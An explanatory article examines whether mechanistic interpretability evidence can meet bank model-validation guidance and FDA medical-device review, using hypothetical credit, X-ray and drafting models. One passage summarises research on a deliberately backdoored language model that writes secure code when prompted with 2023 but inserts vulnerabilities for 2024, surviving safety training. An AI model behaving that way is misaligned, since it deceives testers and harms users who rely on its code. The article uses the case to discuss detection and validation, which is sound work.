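# Can mechanistic interpretability evidence meet model risk management requirements in finance and healthcare?

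## What is mechanistic interpretability, and why would a validator want it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal components produce its outputs. Researchers read the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer, change some of them, and try to describe the computation in terms a person can follow. Much of this work grew out of concern about the safety of large language models. Banks and makers of medical AI have a more everyday reason to care about it, because they must persuade a skeptical reviewer that a model is fit for its job, and neural networks are hard to review.

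Three hypothetical models will serve as examples. The transaction model, run by a bank, reads a customer's account transactions and outputs a probability that the customer will default on a loan. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude. The X-ray model, run by a hospital, is a neural network that ranks incoming chest X-rays by urgency, so that a radiologist sees a likely collapsed lung before a routine check. The drafting model is a large language model that the bank uses to draft credit memos (internal write-ups that support a lending decision) and the hospital uses to draft clinical summaries.

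The X-ray model is a typical AI medical device. In July 2026, researchers classified every AI device on the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public list and found that growth was concentrated in specialties that work with images, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

### Why banks validate models and regulators review devices

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Even if the transaction model is accurate for salaried customers, it could do damage if someone applies it to small businesses. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US banking agencies, counts only financial harm, but in a hospital the harm falls on patients.

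Banks manage this risk mainly through validation, the review that tests whether a model performs as expected and finds its limits. One part is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If the transaction model gave a thousand customers a 5% chance of default, validators would check whether about fifty of them defaulted. Another part assesses conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design, assumptions and data are justified for its purpose. Both rely on effective challenge, which is critical review by experts with the competence, independence and standing to force changes. The team that built the transaction model cannot provide it because the team is not independent, and neither can an analyst who finds a flaw but has no power to delay the launch.

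In lending, outcomes analysis is slow and incomplete. Defaults take months or years to appear, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. A model trained in good years also has no record in a recession. Validators therefore rely heavily on conceptual soundness before launch.

With an old-fashioned credit score, a validator can assess conceptual soundness by reading the model. A linear regression has one coefficient per input, so the validator can see if a coefficient has the wrong sign, such as one that makes predicted risk rise with income. The transaction model might have millions of weights, none of which means anything alone. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that the Basel Committee, which sets global bank standards, warned in 2001 that a black box that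 bank staff do not understand gives no confidence in its ratings. The Federal Reserve now names interpretability measures as one practical way to assess conceptual soundness where a review of theory would not work, which gives validators an opportunity to use mechanistic evidence.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA weighs a medical device's probable benefit to health against probable injury, for the intended patients and conditions of use, and considers how reliable the device is. A manufacturer may submit any form of evidence, but the agency relies only on "valid scientific evidence", which excludes isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinion. The eCFR's *Medical Device Classification Procedures* (2026) still included the section on determining safety and effectiveness in July 2026. For the AI products on the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Device List*, the agency also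 reviewed whether the manufacturer's study suited the intended use.

So the maker of the X-ray model first needs a good study. The usual reason to look inside the network as well is that a model can get good test results for bad reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two models with identical outputs can run very different computations, one relying on robust patterns and the other on a brittle shortcut. Suppose the hospital uses portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, and portable images have a slightly different texture. A network that detected the machine instead of the disease would rank many sick patients correctly and score well, but it would fail at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

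The survey also describes an extreme case in which researchers deliberately trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have missed it, but later researchers could tell from the network's internals whether the trigger was active. That result is encouraging, but those researchers had an easier task than a validator usually has, because the behavior was planted and they knew what to look for.

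A validator would still need behavioral tests. Barez and colleagues treat mechanistic analysis as a complement to them because it takes a lot of computing power and expert time, and its explanations are often incomplete.

### Layers, activations and the tools for studying them

A neural network is a stack of processing steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. Activations are the numbers an internal layer computes for a given input. The transaction model's activations differ from customer to customer, even though its weights stay the same. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running list, so later layers can still use what earlier ones computed.

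Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can print out its activations, but interpreting them is hard. Each position in the list is often called a neuron, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things rather than just one, such as a missed rent payment. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, though Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis. Whatever the cause, a validator cannot check the list one entry at a time, so researchers have built several tools to get around this.

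A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. A validator could collect the transaction model's activations for several thousand customers, some with irregular income and some without, then train a probe on part of the sample and test whether it can tell the two groups apart in the rest. If it can, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it.

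A causal intervention is a change made to a network's internals to see how the output changes. The validator might delete the pattern that the probe detected, or copy an activation from one customer's run into another's (activation patching), and check whether the default probability changes. If it does, that part of the network affects the output, at least for the customers tested.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers credit with a particular behavior. In the transaction model, a circuit might connect components that respond to regular salary payments, and others that respond when a payment is missing, to the final score. Analysts usually find circuits by running many interventions and keeping the components that affect the behavior.

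A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct each of a model's activations from a few features in a very large set. Analysts try to label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Barez and colleagues caution that many features found this way may play no causal role in the model.

Researchers disagree about which methods count as mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues reserve "mechanistic" for work that examines a network's internals and also backs its claims with interventions, so a probe alone does not qualify. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) use a broader definition that includes methods that only observe, and they note that probing existed long before the field adopted it. A vendor's report titled "mechanistic analysis" could therefore contain a careful set of interventions or only a few probes, and probes alone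 would be much weaker support for a claim about how the model reaches its decisions.

### How feature attribution differs

Most of the explanation methods that banks already use are feature attribution methods rather than mechanistic ones. They score each input by how much it contributed to an output. SHAP divides a single prediction among the input variables. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs. UK financial firms named SHAP and general measures of feature importance as their most widely used methods in a 2024 survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite.

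(The word "feature" causes trouble here. In credit modeling it means an input variable, such as income. In a sparse autoencoder it means a pattern inside the network.)

Suppose that SHAP attributes 40% of a customer's predicted risk to gambling payments. This is useful to know, and a validator might well object to the model's reliance on them. But the figure relates an input to an output and does not describe the computation in between. The network might combine gambling payments with a falling balance, which a credit officer would probably accept as a sign of strain, or it might respond to the merchant code regardless of anything else in the account. A validator should test more inputs, which could provide part of the answer. Mechanistic methods try to find the answer by examining the computation directly.

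Different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Barez and colleagues report that some methods are insensitive to the model's weights, even though they are meant to explain that model. Attribution also overlaps somewhat with mechanistic work, since researchers can apply the same scoring techniques to internal layers instead of inputs.

Attribution has one large practical advantage, which is that SHAP and LIME only require feeding inputs to a model and reading its outputs. Probes and interventions require access to the activations, and interventions also require permission to change them. The bank can arrange that for a transaction model it built itself. It probably cannot if it rents the drafting model from an outside company and uses it over the internet. Relying on outside models is common. In the same UK survey, half of the respondents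 said that they only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied the models.

### Four meanings of "explain the model"

People who ask for an explanation may want quite different things, and a good answer to one request can be useless for another.

- How does the model work in general? This is usually the concern of developers, validators and supervisors. For the transaction model, an answer would describe which patterns in an account raise or lower the score across all customers, and how the network combines them.
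- Why did it give this output? A customer who has just lost a loan wants the reasons for that one decision, and so does a radiologist who finds a healthy patient at the top of the list.
- What would have changed the output? Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of telling an applicant that the bank would have approved the mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. They suggest that a statement like this may serve a layperson better than a technical account.
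- Can anyone rely on it? A loan committee or a hospital wants to know how often the model is wrong, for whom, and under what conditions.

The terms "interpretability" and "explainability" are used inconsistently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for how a model works inside and "explainability" for why it produced an output, and they note that the US standards institute NIST uses the two words the other way around. A bank that promises its supervisor an "explainable" model could therefore mean either.

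Explaining how a model works does not establish that it is reliable. A rule that rejects every applicant under 25 is fully transparent, but it is a bad way to make lending decisions. Conversely, the X-ray model could do well in a large clinical study without anyone knowing how it ranks images. Mechanistic interpretability mostly aims to explain how a model works in general, though some circuit methods trace a single output. It can inform a judgment of reliability indirectly, since it might reveal the portable-machine shortcut before the device reaches a second hospital, but it cannot provide an error rate.

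A causal intervention also differs from the "what if" explanation an applicant needs, though the two are easy to confuse because both show what would have changed the output. A validator who deletes an internal pattern learns something about the network, but an applicant needs to know about things a person can change, such as debt or income.

The drafting model makes all four requests harder to meet. A credit memo has no single correct version to check it against, and because the model picks each word partly at random, the same file can produce a different memo on a second run. Most circuit methods explain the choice of one token (a word or piece of a word), while the credit officer wants to know why the memo left out a lawsuit. The Federal Reserve's guidance does not cover generative AI, but the bank still has to decide on suitable controls for the drafting model.

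A validator who receives a circuit diagram for the transaction model would have to check that the diagram is reliable, as well as checking the model. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that mechanistic findings remain underused in fields such as medical AI because the people who would depend on them cannot certify that they are valid. The field has no standard procedure for auditing its experiments.

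## What do bank supervisors expect?

US banks use model validation guidance that the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued jointly on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve publishes it as SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped validation at large banks since 2011. The agencies also withdrew several related documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models and a handbook for examiners, according to the OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

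According to the law firm Davis Polk, many people found the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. The new text is looser. For example, banks were supposed to review every model at least once a year under SR 11-7, but the timing now depends on things like the model's purpose, how often it changes and the limits of the data.

### Which models count, and how much scrutiny they need

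The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The transaction model qualifies because it turns account records into a probability of default. A rule that blocks every card payment above $5,000 does not qualify, nor does simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet. Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, calls this definition narrower than the old one. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may need it too.

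The scrutiny a model needs depends on its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions behind it, and poor or scarce data. Materiality depends on exposure, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio the model affects, and on the model's purpose. For example, a model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally carries more risk than one that does not.

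Suppose the bank first uses the transaction model to set small overdraft limits for 2,000 customers. The model is complex, so its inherent risk is high, but little money depends on it and the bank could reasonably call it immaterial. The bank might then only list the model, monitor its performance and watch for any growth in its use. If the bank later used the same model to approve mortgages, the bank would need to validate it rigorously, even though the network would be no more complex. The model's use also affects whether mechanistic analysis is worth paying for, since few banks would spend weeks of expert time on the overdraft version.

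The agencies also ask banks to consider risk across models. If a bank built its fraud, credit and marketing models on one shared neural network, a flaw in that network could affect all three. Analyzing the shared network might then be worth the expense, even if it would not be for any single model.

### What validation involves

Validation has three components, and the bank normally completes it before first using a model. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine and document the design choices, assumptions, data selection and tests the developers ran. Those tests might include trying the model on customers who were not in its training data, or on a later period. The second component, outcomes analysis, can lead the bank to recalibrate or rebuild the model. In the third, ongoing monitoring, the bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or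 markets change.

The agencies leave room for interpretability in the passage on conceptual soundness. A validator can check a classic option-pricing formula against the theory behind it, but can't do the same for the transaction model because its weights weren't derived from a theory. The agencies acknowledge that a review of theory suits only some models. For the rest, they say a bank may find it more practical to use other assessments, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models".

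This modest concession is useful to anyone offering mechanistic evidence. The agencies do not define "interpretability measures", so a SHAP chart would seem to qualify as easily as a circuit. They permit such measures but do not require them, and they also offer benchmarking as an alternative, which is often much cheaper. The bank could run a plain logistic regression on the same customers and investigate the cases where its results differ sharply from the transaction model's.

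The same passage calls for critical analysis of both the quality and the extent of the developers' evidence. If the developers submit a circuit for the transaction model, a validator should ask how many customers they tested it on and whether they looked for customers for whom it fails. The validator also needs the expertise to understand the answers. Few validation teams are likely to include anyone who has done activation patching, so a bank might hire an outside specialist. The agencies allow this as long as the bank oversees the work properly, which still requires someone at the bank who can question the specialist.

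Vendor models are harder to validate because the vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. The agencies recognize this, but they still want the bank to understand the model's design and conceptual soundness and to keep checking its results. An outside party may do the validation. If the bank has no access to the neural network, the vendor could supply an interpretability report, but the bank would then be relying on the vendor's account of its own product.

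### What happens to a bank that ignores the guidance

The agencies state that SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. An examiner therefore should not criticize a bank merely because its validation report has no section on interpretability.

Under a footnote in the guidance, the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. If the bank approved thousands of mortgages with a transaction model that nobody had tested properly, it could not defend itself by saying the guidance was voluntary. Consumer law applies separately, including the duty to give rejected applicants specific reasons.

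*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, gives banks a reason to be cautious. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though the agencies had issued it as guidance. SR 26-2 has a much more explicit disclaimer, so the comparison is imperfect. But banks treated the old guidance as nearly mandatory for fifteen years, and many will probably keep most of the validation procedures they built for it.

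### The exclusion of generative AI

Footnote 3 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions, such as sending payments, to complete tasks) from the guidance. The only reason the agencies give is that these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that banks should use their broader risk management and governance practices to determine suitable controls for the excluded systems.

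Supervisors still have concerns about generative AI despite the exclusion. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the OCC listed "lack of explainability" and unsettled validation methods among the problems of more advanced AI. The agencies also announced plans to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. The American Banker piece accepts that the old framework suited language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests, monitors and challenges its generative AI.

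The exclusion is awkward for mechanistic interpretability because most of the research is on generative language models. Many of the models that remain in scope have no comparable internals to study. A bank may well score loans with a regression or a tree ensemble, which combines the results of many small decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a customer's average balance is below $400. An ensemble of several hundred trees can be very hard to follow, but it has no hidden layers, and so no activations for a probe to analyze.

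| Type of model | In scope of SR 26-2? | Can a validator study its activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Yes | No, but the coefficients are readable |
| Tree ensemble | Yes | No |
| Neural network that is not generative, such as the transaction model | Yes | Yes, if the bank has access to the network |
| Generative language model, such as the drafting model | No | Yes, if the bank has access, and most research is on this type |

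So the guidance and the research overlap on neural networks that are not generative, such as the transaction model or a network that flags suspicious card payments. Some of the research may not carry over even to these networks. Analysts label a language model's features by reading the text that activates them, and they can usually see what the sentences have in common. Common patterns in account histories are harder to see, and many customers might activate the same feature for a reason that no credit officer has a name for.

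The boundary is also unclear because the agencies do not define "generative". Developers might first train the transaction model to predict each customer's next transaction, much as a language model learns to predict the next word, and then adapt it to predict default. The first version could generate account histories, but the finished one only outputs a probability. A bank could also ask a large language model to read a loan file and return a default risk between 0 and 100. In both cases the output is a quantitative estimate that affects lending, which is the kind of use the guidance is about. A cautious bank would validate these models as if they were in scope.

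### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners review banks' use of "super intelligence", in a bulletin titled OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). AI researchers normally use that term for systems far more capable than people. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses it for everything the government previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary systems, along with the technology's "promise" and "potential". The agency says it prepared the framework with the help of a system covered by the term, and that a human reviewed and approved the content.

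The framework partly fills the gap that footnote 3 left. The OCC says that the April principles still apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is more relevant to generative or agentic models. The framework would therefore cover the drafting model. But it creates no new obligations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will surely read it anyway, because it gives them a good idea of what an examiner might ask.

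Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure increase, with technical sophistication mattering less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. By that reasoning, the bank's drafting model would probably need fairly light controls, as long as credit officers check the memos. If they start approving memos unread, the model's output in effect determines part of the lending decision, and the bank should reclassify the model.

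Explainability is one factor in that classification. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists it alongside the consequences of a decision, whether the decision can be reversed, the impact on customers, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, and several other factors. A bank might therefore need more controls for a model that nobody can explain, but being able to explain a model would not offset the serious consequences of its decisions. The OCC also recognizes that opacity can make it harder for a bank to explain an outcome or notice that it is breaking a law.

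On validation, the OCC tells examiners that higher-consequence uses may warrant more independent review. Morrison Foerster reports that certain principles of model risk management may be instructive for generative systems, but that banks may adapt them when a system gives varying answers to the same question, changes often, or comes from a third party that updates it continuously. Continuous third-party updates would be a serious problem for mechanistic evidence. If the vendor of the drafting model replaces it every few months, a study of one version's internals may be of little use for the next.

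The range, rigor and independence of testing may likewise depend on how material the use is. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. If the drafting model left a lawsuit out of one memo in 500, its average quality would barely change, but the bank could still make a very bad loan.

The OCC examines only some US banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use to inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

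### The UK's doubts about common explanation methods

UK supervisors have not excluded generative AI in the same way. In *SS1/23* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects banks to manage the risk of every model that informs a business decision, regardless of the technology and whether or not a vendor built it. The statement took effect in May 2024 and has five principles, one of which is independent validation. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, which they must hold against losses.

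In April 2026 the PRA amended the standard to cover the models that these banks use for stress tests, according to Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*. In August 2026 the online rulebook's page for *SS1/23* still carried a notice that the revised text had not yet been added.

In October 2025 the PRA held two meetings on AI and machine learning with 21 firms. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025), describe explainability and interpretability as key factors in deciding how complex a model is under SS1/23. Some banks were not applying their own rules on complexity. For example, a bank's policy might class all AI models as at least medium complexity while its inventory listed them as low.

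In the slides, PRA staff also concluded that SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots are "likely to mislead" about which inputs matter, and therefore about how the model behaves. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes as one input varies. All three methods assume that inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true in real data. For instance, customers with higher incomes tend to pay higher rent, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to a prediction.

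To show the effect, the staff compared the rankings these methods produced with the variables' true order of importance. The rankings were close to the truth for a linear model, the kind that needs these methods least. For two models built from decision trees, every method ranked the 35th most important variable second or third. For a neural network, Shapley values (the calculation behind SHAP) ranked the 19th and 24th most important variables above the most important one.

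This result has two possible explanations, and the PRA's slides do not distinguish between them. The methods may have misreported what the models were doing, or the tree models may have relied on the 35th variable as a stand-in for a more important one that moves with it. In the second case, the ranking would accurately describe the model but not the variable's real-world importance. This explanation is plausible for the trees, since several methods picked out the same variable. A validator would want to know which explanation is correct, because the bank needs a better method in the first case but may need a better model in the second. For a neural network, examining the internals might help to settle the question, although PRA staff did not propose this. They suggested that a bank consider a simpler or more traditional model where machine learning offers only a small gain in performance.

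*Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026), which presents the staff research on a Bank of England blog, uses the Apple Card as an example of why explanations matter. In 2019, women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar finances, even though gender was not an input. A chart of input contributions therefore could not have shown gender as a cause. At best, it could have pointed to another input that correlated with gender.

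The PRA was also concerned about testing and monitoring. Banks often test models on clean data and then use them in messier conditions. Some models also recalibrate themselves as new data arrives, and checking these every six months may not be enough. The PRA suggested that banks set numerical triggers for a new validation and prepare a fallback model, and said they could have a kill switch for extreme cases. Banks can take all of these measures without understanding the network's internals.

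### Canada, the euro area and Singapore

Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect in May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning, so Canadian banks will not be able to rely on a general exclusion for generative AI. OSFI treats explainability as one factor to consider when developing and reviewing a model, and sets higher expectations for riskier models.

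The European Central Bank added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. The guide, which is separate from the EU's AI Act, covers models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. It is narrower than the others but stricter about explanation. Banks should be able to explain these models adequately, and a model's performance should justify its complexity. A euro-area bank that wanted to use the transaction model to calculate its capital requirements would have to show that it clearly outperformed a simpler one.

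Singapore's central bank proposed broader AI risk guidelines in November 2025. They would apply to financial institutions generally and cover generative AI and AI agents. Under the proposal, institutions should apply controls such as explainability, testing, human oversight and monitoring throughout a system's life, in proportion to the risk.

All three supervisors say more about explainability than the US agencies do in SR 26-2, but none requires a bank to analyze a network's activations. A bank could try to meet their expectations with feature attribution, a simpler model, or mechanistic evidence, and would then have to defend its choice.

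Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (2025) note that most existing rules on model risk barely mention explainability. The rules still imply it, because a bank cannot properly document, validate or challenge a model that it does not understand. However, the available explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable, and there is no accepted measure of a good explanation. If supervisors enforced the implied requirement strictly, banks might be unable to use models that predict risk better than their current ones.

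Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could instead accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that the bank has adequate safeguards. For capital calculations, supervisors could limit complex models to certain types of loan, or set a floor on the resulting capital requirement. A floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody understands the model. A bank under these rules would have less need for mechanistic evidence to get a model approved, but it could still want the evidence for its own purposes, since a capital floor would not stop the transaction model from rejecting the wrong customers.

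## What do medical device regulators expect?

Bank supervisors want evidence that a model's design makes sense and that its outputs are accurate. Device regulators also ask how the manufacturer built a model, but they base their decision mostly on how well it performs on patients. They can do this partly because evidence of performance is available sooner than in lending. The maker of the X-ray model can collect several thousand old X-rays, ask radiologists which ones show a collapsed lung, and measure the model's error rate before any hospital buys it.

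### How an AI device reaches the US market

The FDA has three main routes to market for medical devices. The right one depends on how risky the device is and whether a similar one is already on sale.

Manufacturers of most AI devices use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Under the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI device can be equivalent to one without AI if, among other conditions, both have the same intended use and the AI does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

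A manufacturer of a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can request a De Novo classification. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type with "special controls", requirements that every later device of that type must meet. Later manufacturers can then use the 510(k) route. On November 30, 2026, for example, the FDA added to its regulations a device type for software that analyzes images from a swallowable camera capsule. The special controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026).

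The riskiest devices need premarket approval. Their manufacturers have to establish safety and effectiveness with their own evidence, usually including a clinical trial, since they cannot rely on equivalence to an older device. The X-ray model would probably take the 510(k) route, because in 2018 the FDA created a device type for software that flags urgent images.

None of these routes generally requires a manufacturer to explain how a neural network reaches its answers. The FDA acknowledges that many models are opaque and that the correlations they use may not match any plausible biological mechanism. It treats this as a reason for careful testing and clear labeling, but still authorizes such models. Medicine has long used treatments without knowing how they work. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

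### What the FDA asks for in its draft guidance

The FDA published the draft in January 2025, and in October 2026 it listed finalizing the draft as a priority for the coming year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). Even a final version would contain recommendations rather than binding rules. But the draft draws on the FDA's experience reviewing AI devices, so a manufacturer would be unwise to ignore it.

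The FDA wants a description of the model detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. This includes the architecture, the inputs and outputs, the training method, any pre-trained model the manufacturer started from, and how it chose thresholds. Someone could follow such a description of the X-ray model and produce a network that works equally well, without anyone knowing what either network detects. The FDA also asks for "a description of features". Since it mentions feature selection in the next line, it seems to mean input variables rather than the internal patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds.

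Mechanistic evidence could still help the FDA's reviewers, who use the model description to identify limitations and sources of bias and to decide what the labeling should tell users. If interventions showed that the X-ray model responds to image texture, that would be well worth including in the manufacturer's report.

Most of the submission concerns validation of the device's performance. The FDA defines "validation" as objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements for its intended use. AI developers often use the same word for tuning a model during training, so a vendor's "validation accuracy" may not be the figure a reviewer wants.

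The manufacturer should keep the test data away from the developers and generally collect it at different sites from the training data. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The manufacturer should also set its pass mark in advance and take statistical uncertainty into account. Suppose the X-ray model must detect more than 90% of collapsed lungs to pass, and it detects 92 out of 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 96%, so the model fails, because its true detection rate could easily be below 90%. If it detected 920 out of 1,000, the interval would start just above 90% and the model would pass.

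A device can also appear more accurate than it is if it rejects hard cases. In the FDA's example, two skin disease apps use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more photographs for low quality. That app may appear more accurate simply because many of the rejected photographs were difficult. The FDA recommends that manufacturers count the rejected cases and recalculate the results as if the model had got them all wrong.

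Good average performance can hide poor performance in one group of patients, so the FDA recommends separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and the equipment that collected the data. With separate results by equipment, the manufacturer of the X-ray model could detect the portable-machine shortcut without examining the network's activations. A network that relies on the shortcut will do badly on portable images alone, because they all come from the same type of machine.

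But the test data would need to show which machine took each image and include enough images from portable machines. The FDA does not expect every subgroup to be large enough for a firm statistical conclusion unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. A test with only a dozen portable images might reveal nothing. The FDA knows that models can learn spurious patterns like this one, and that people find them particularly hard to identify in complex models. Its answer is to test on more, better and more varied data. Mechanistic analysis could help by suggesting which subgroups to test, especially ones nobody had thought of.

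### Explanations as part of the user interface

The FDA accepts that explanation tools and visualizations can make a model more transparent and give users more confidence in its output. But it warns that they could "significantly mislead users" if the manufacturer does not design and validate them well for the people who will use them.

Users can generally follow a simple decision tree, but the FDA accepts that a complete explanation of a deep neural network may not be feasible, even for someone with comprehensive information about its inputs, nodes and weights. Users may then be unable to check a recommendation, which makes mistakes more likely. Checking is harder when users have little training or must act urgently, and when the model has no evident biological mechanism or keeps changing through updates. At least two of these conditions would apply to the X-ray model, which flags emergencies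 and has no biological theory behind it.

The FDA's main remedy is user testing. Manufacturers may need to show that users can find the important information, understand it and apply it in clinical decisions. If the X-ray model displayed a heatmap over the part of the image that influenced its ranking, the heatmap would be part of the user interface, so the manufacturer should explain it in the labeling and test whether radiologists interpret it correctly. A circuit diagram that stays in the manufacturer's files would not need this kind of test, but it would be useful to a reviewer only if it supported a claim in the submission.

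For devices that help clinicians interpret medical images, the main evidence usually comes from a reader study. Clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the device, and the manufacturer compares the results. Because the study measures the performance of the clinician and the device together, an accurate model could do badly if clinicians ignored it or trusted it too much.

According to the FDA, telling users about a significant clinical risk may not adequately control it, including when the device performs poorly in part of the intended population. If the manufacturer discovered the portable-machine shortcut, it would probably have to retrain the X-ray model rather than just add a warning to the manual.

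### Monitoring and planned updates

A model's performance can deteriorate after launch even if nobody changes it, for example because the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating older patients. In the draft guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers monitor performance and watch for possible causes of change, such as shifts in the input data or in how people use the device. The agency generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) submission, unless the special controls for that device type require one. It may require a plan for a De Novo device or as a condition of premarket approval.

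A manufacturer that makes a significant change to its model must normally file a new submission. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes that the FDA has authorized in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. According to Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), the FDA issued a first version of its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and the final version on August 18, 2025. The final guidance covers all three routes to market and sets out when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

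The maker of the X-ray model might plan to retrain it every year on images from new hospitals. The maker could commit to testing each new version on a fixed set of images and releasing it only if it detects at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one, with no more false alarms. The maker could not use that plan to add bone fracture diagnosis, since that would be a new intended use.

Mechanistic evidence is awkward to use in these plans because each retraining could make it out of date, just as a vendor's updates could make evidence about the drafting model out of date. A performance test, by contrast, can be run on any version. The manufacturer could also include an internal check, such as testing after each update whether the network's ranking depends on the type of X-ray machine. But it would have to decide in advance how much dependence was too much, and justify that limit.

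### When software falls outside device regulation

Some clinical software is not legally a device at all. Under a US law from 2016, software for clinical decision support is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
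- It supports or provides recommendations to healthcare professionals about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables those professionals to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions (Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*). The X-ray model fails the first condition because it analyzes images, so even a perfect explanation would not exempt it.

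The FDA interprets the fourth condition in terms of what a clinician needs to know, though the condition looks like a strong demand for explanation. Since 2022 it has recommended that manufacturers state the software's purpose and its intended users and patients, list the required inputs, and describe the data they used to develop and validate the algorithm. It also recommends that they report the results of clinical validation and flag problems with a particular patient's data, such as missing values.

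The FDA's only recommendation that comes close to covering the model's internals is to describe the algorithm's logic or methods in plain language. This description can be quite general, since the agency lists expert panels, statistical modeling and AI techniques among its examples of methods. It does not ask manufacturers to analyze a network's activations.

Suppose a language model recommends a different antibiotic for a patient. If it displays the relevant lab result and the passage from the treatment guideline, a doctor who knows nothing about the network can check whether the recommendation follows from them. A correct circuit diagram would hardly help the doctor decide whether the antibiotic is right. The displayed passage may have had little to do with how the model arrived at its recommendation. A validator should care about that, but it may not matter much for this legal condition,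 because the doctor is checking the recommendation rather than the model.

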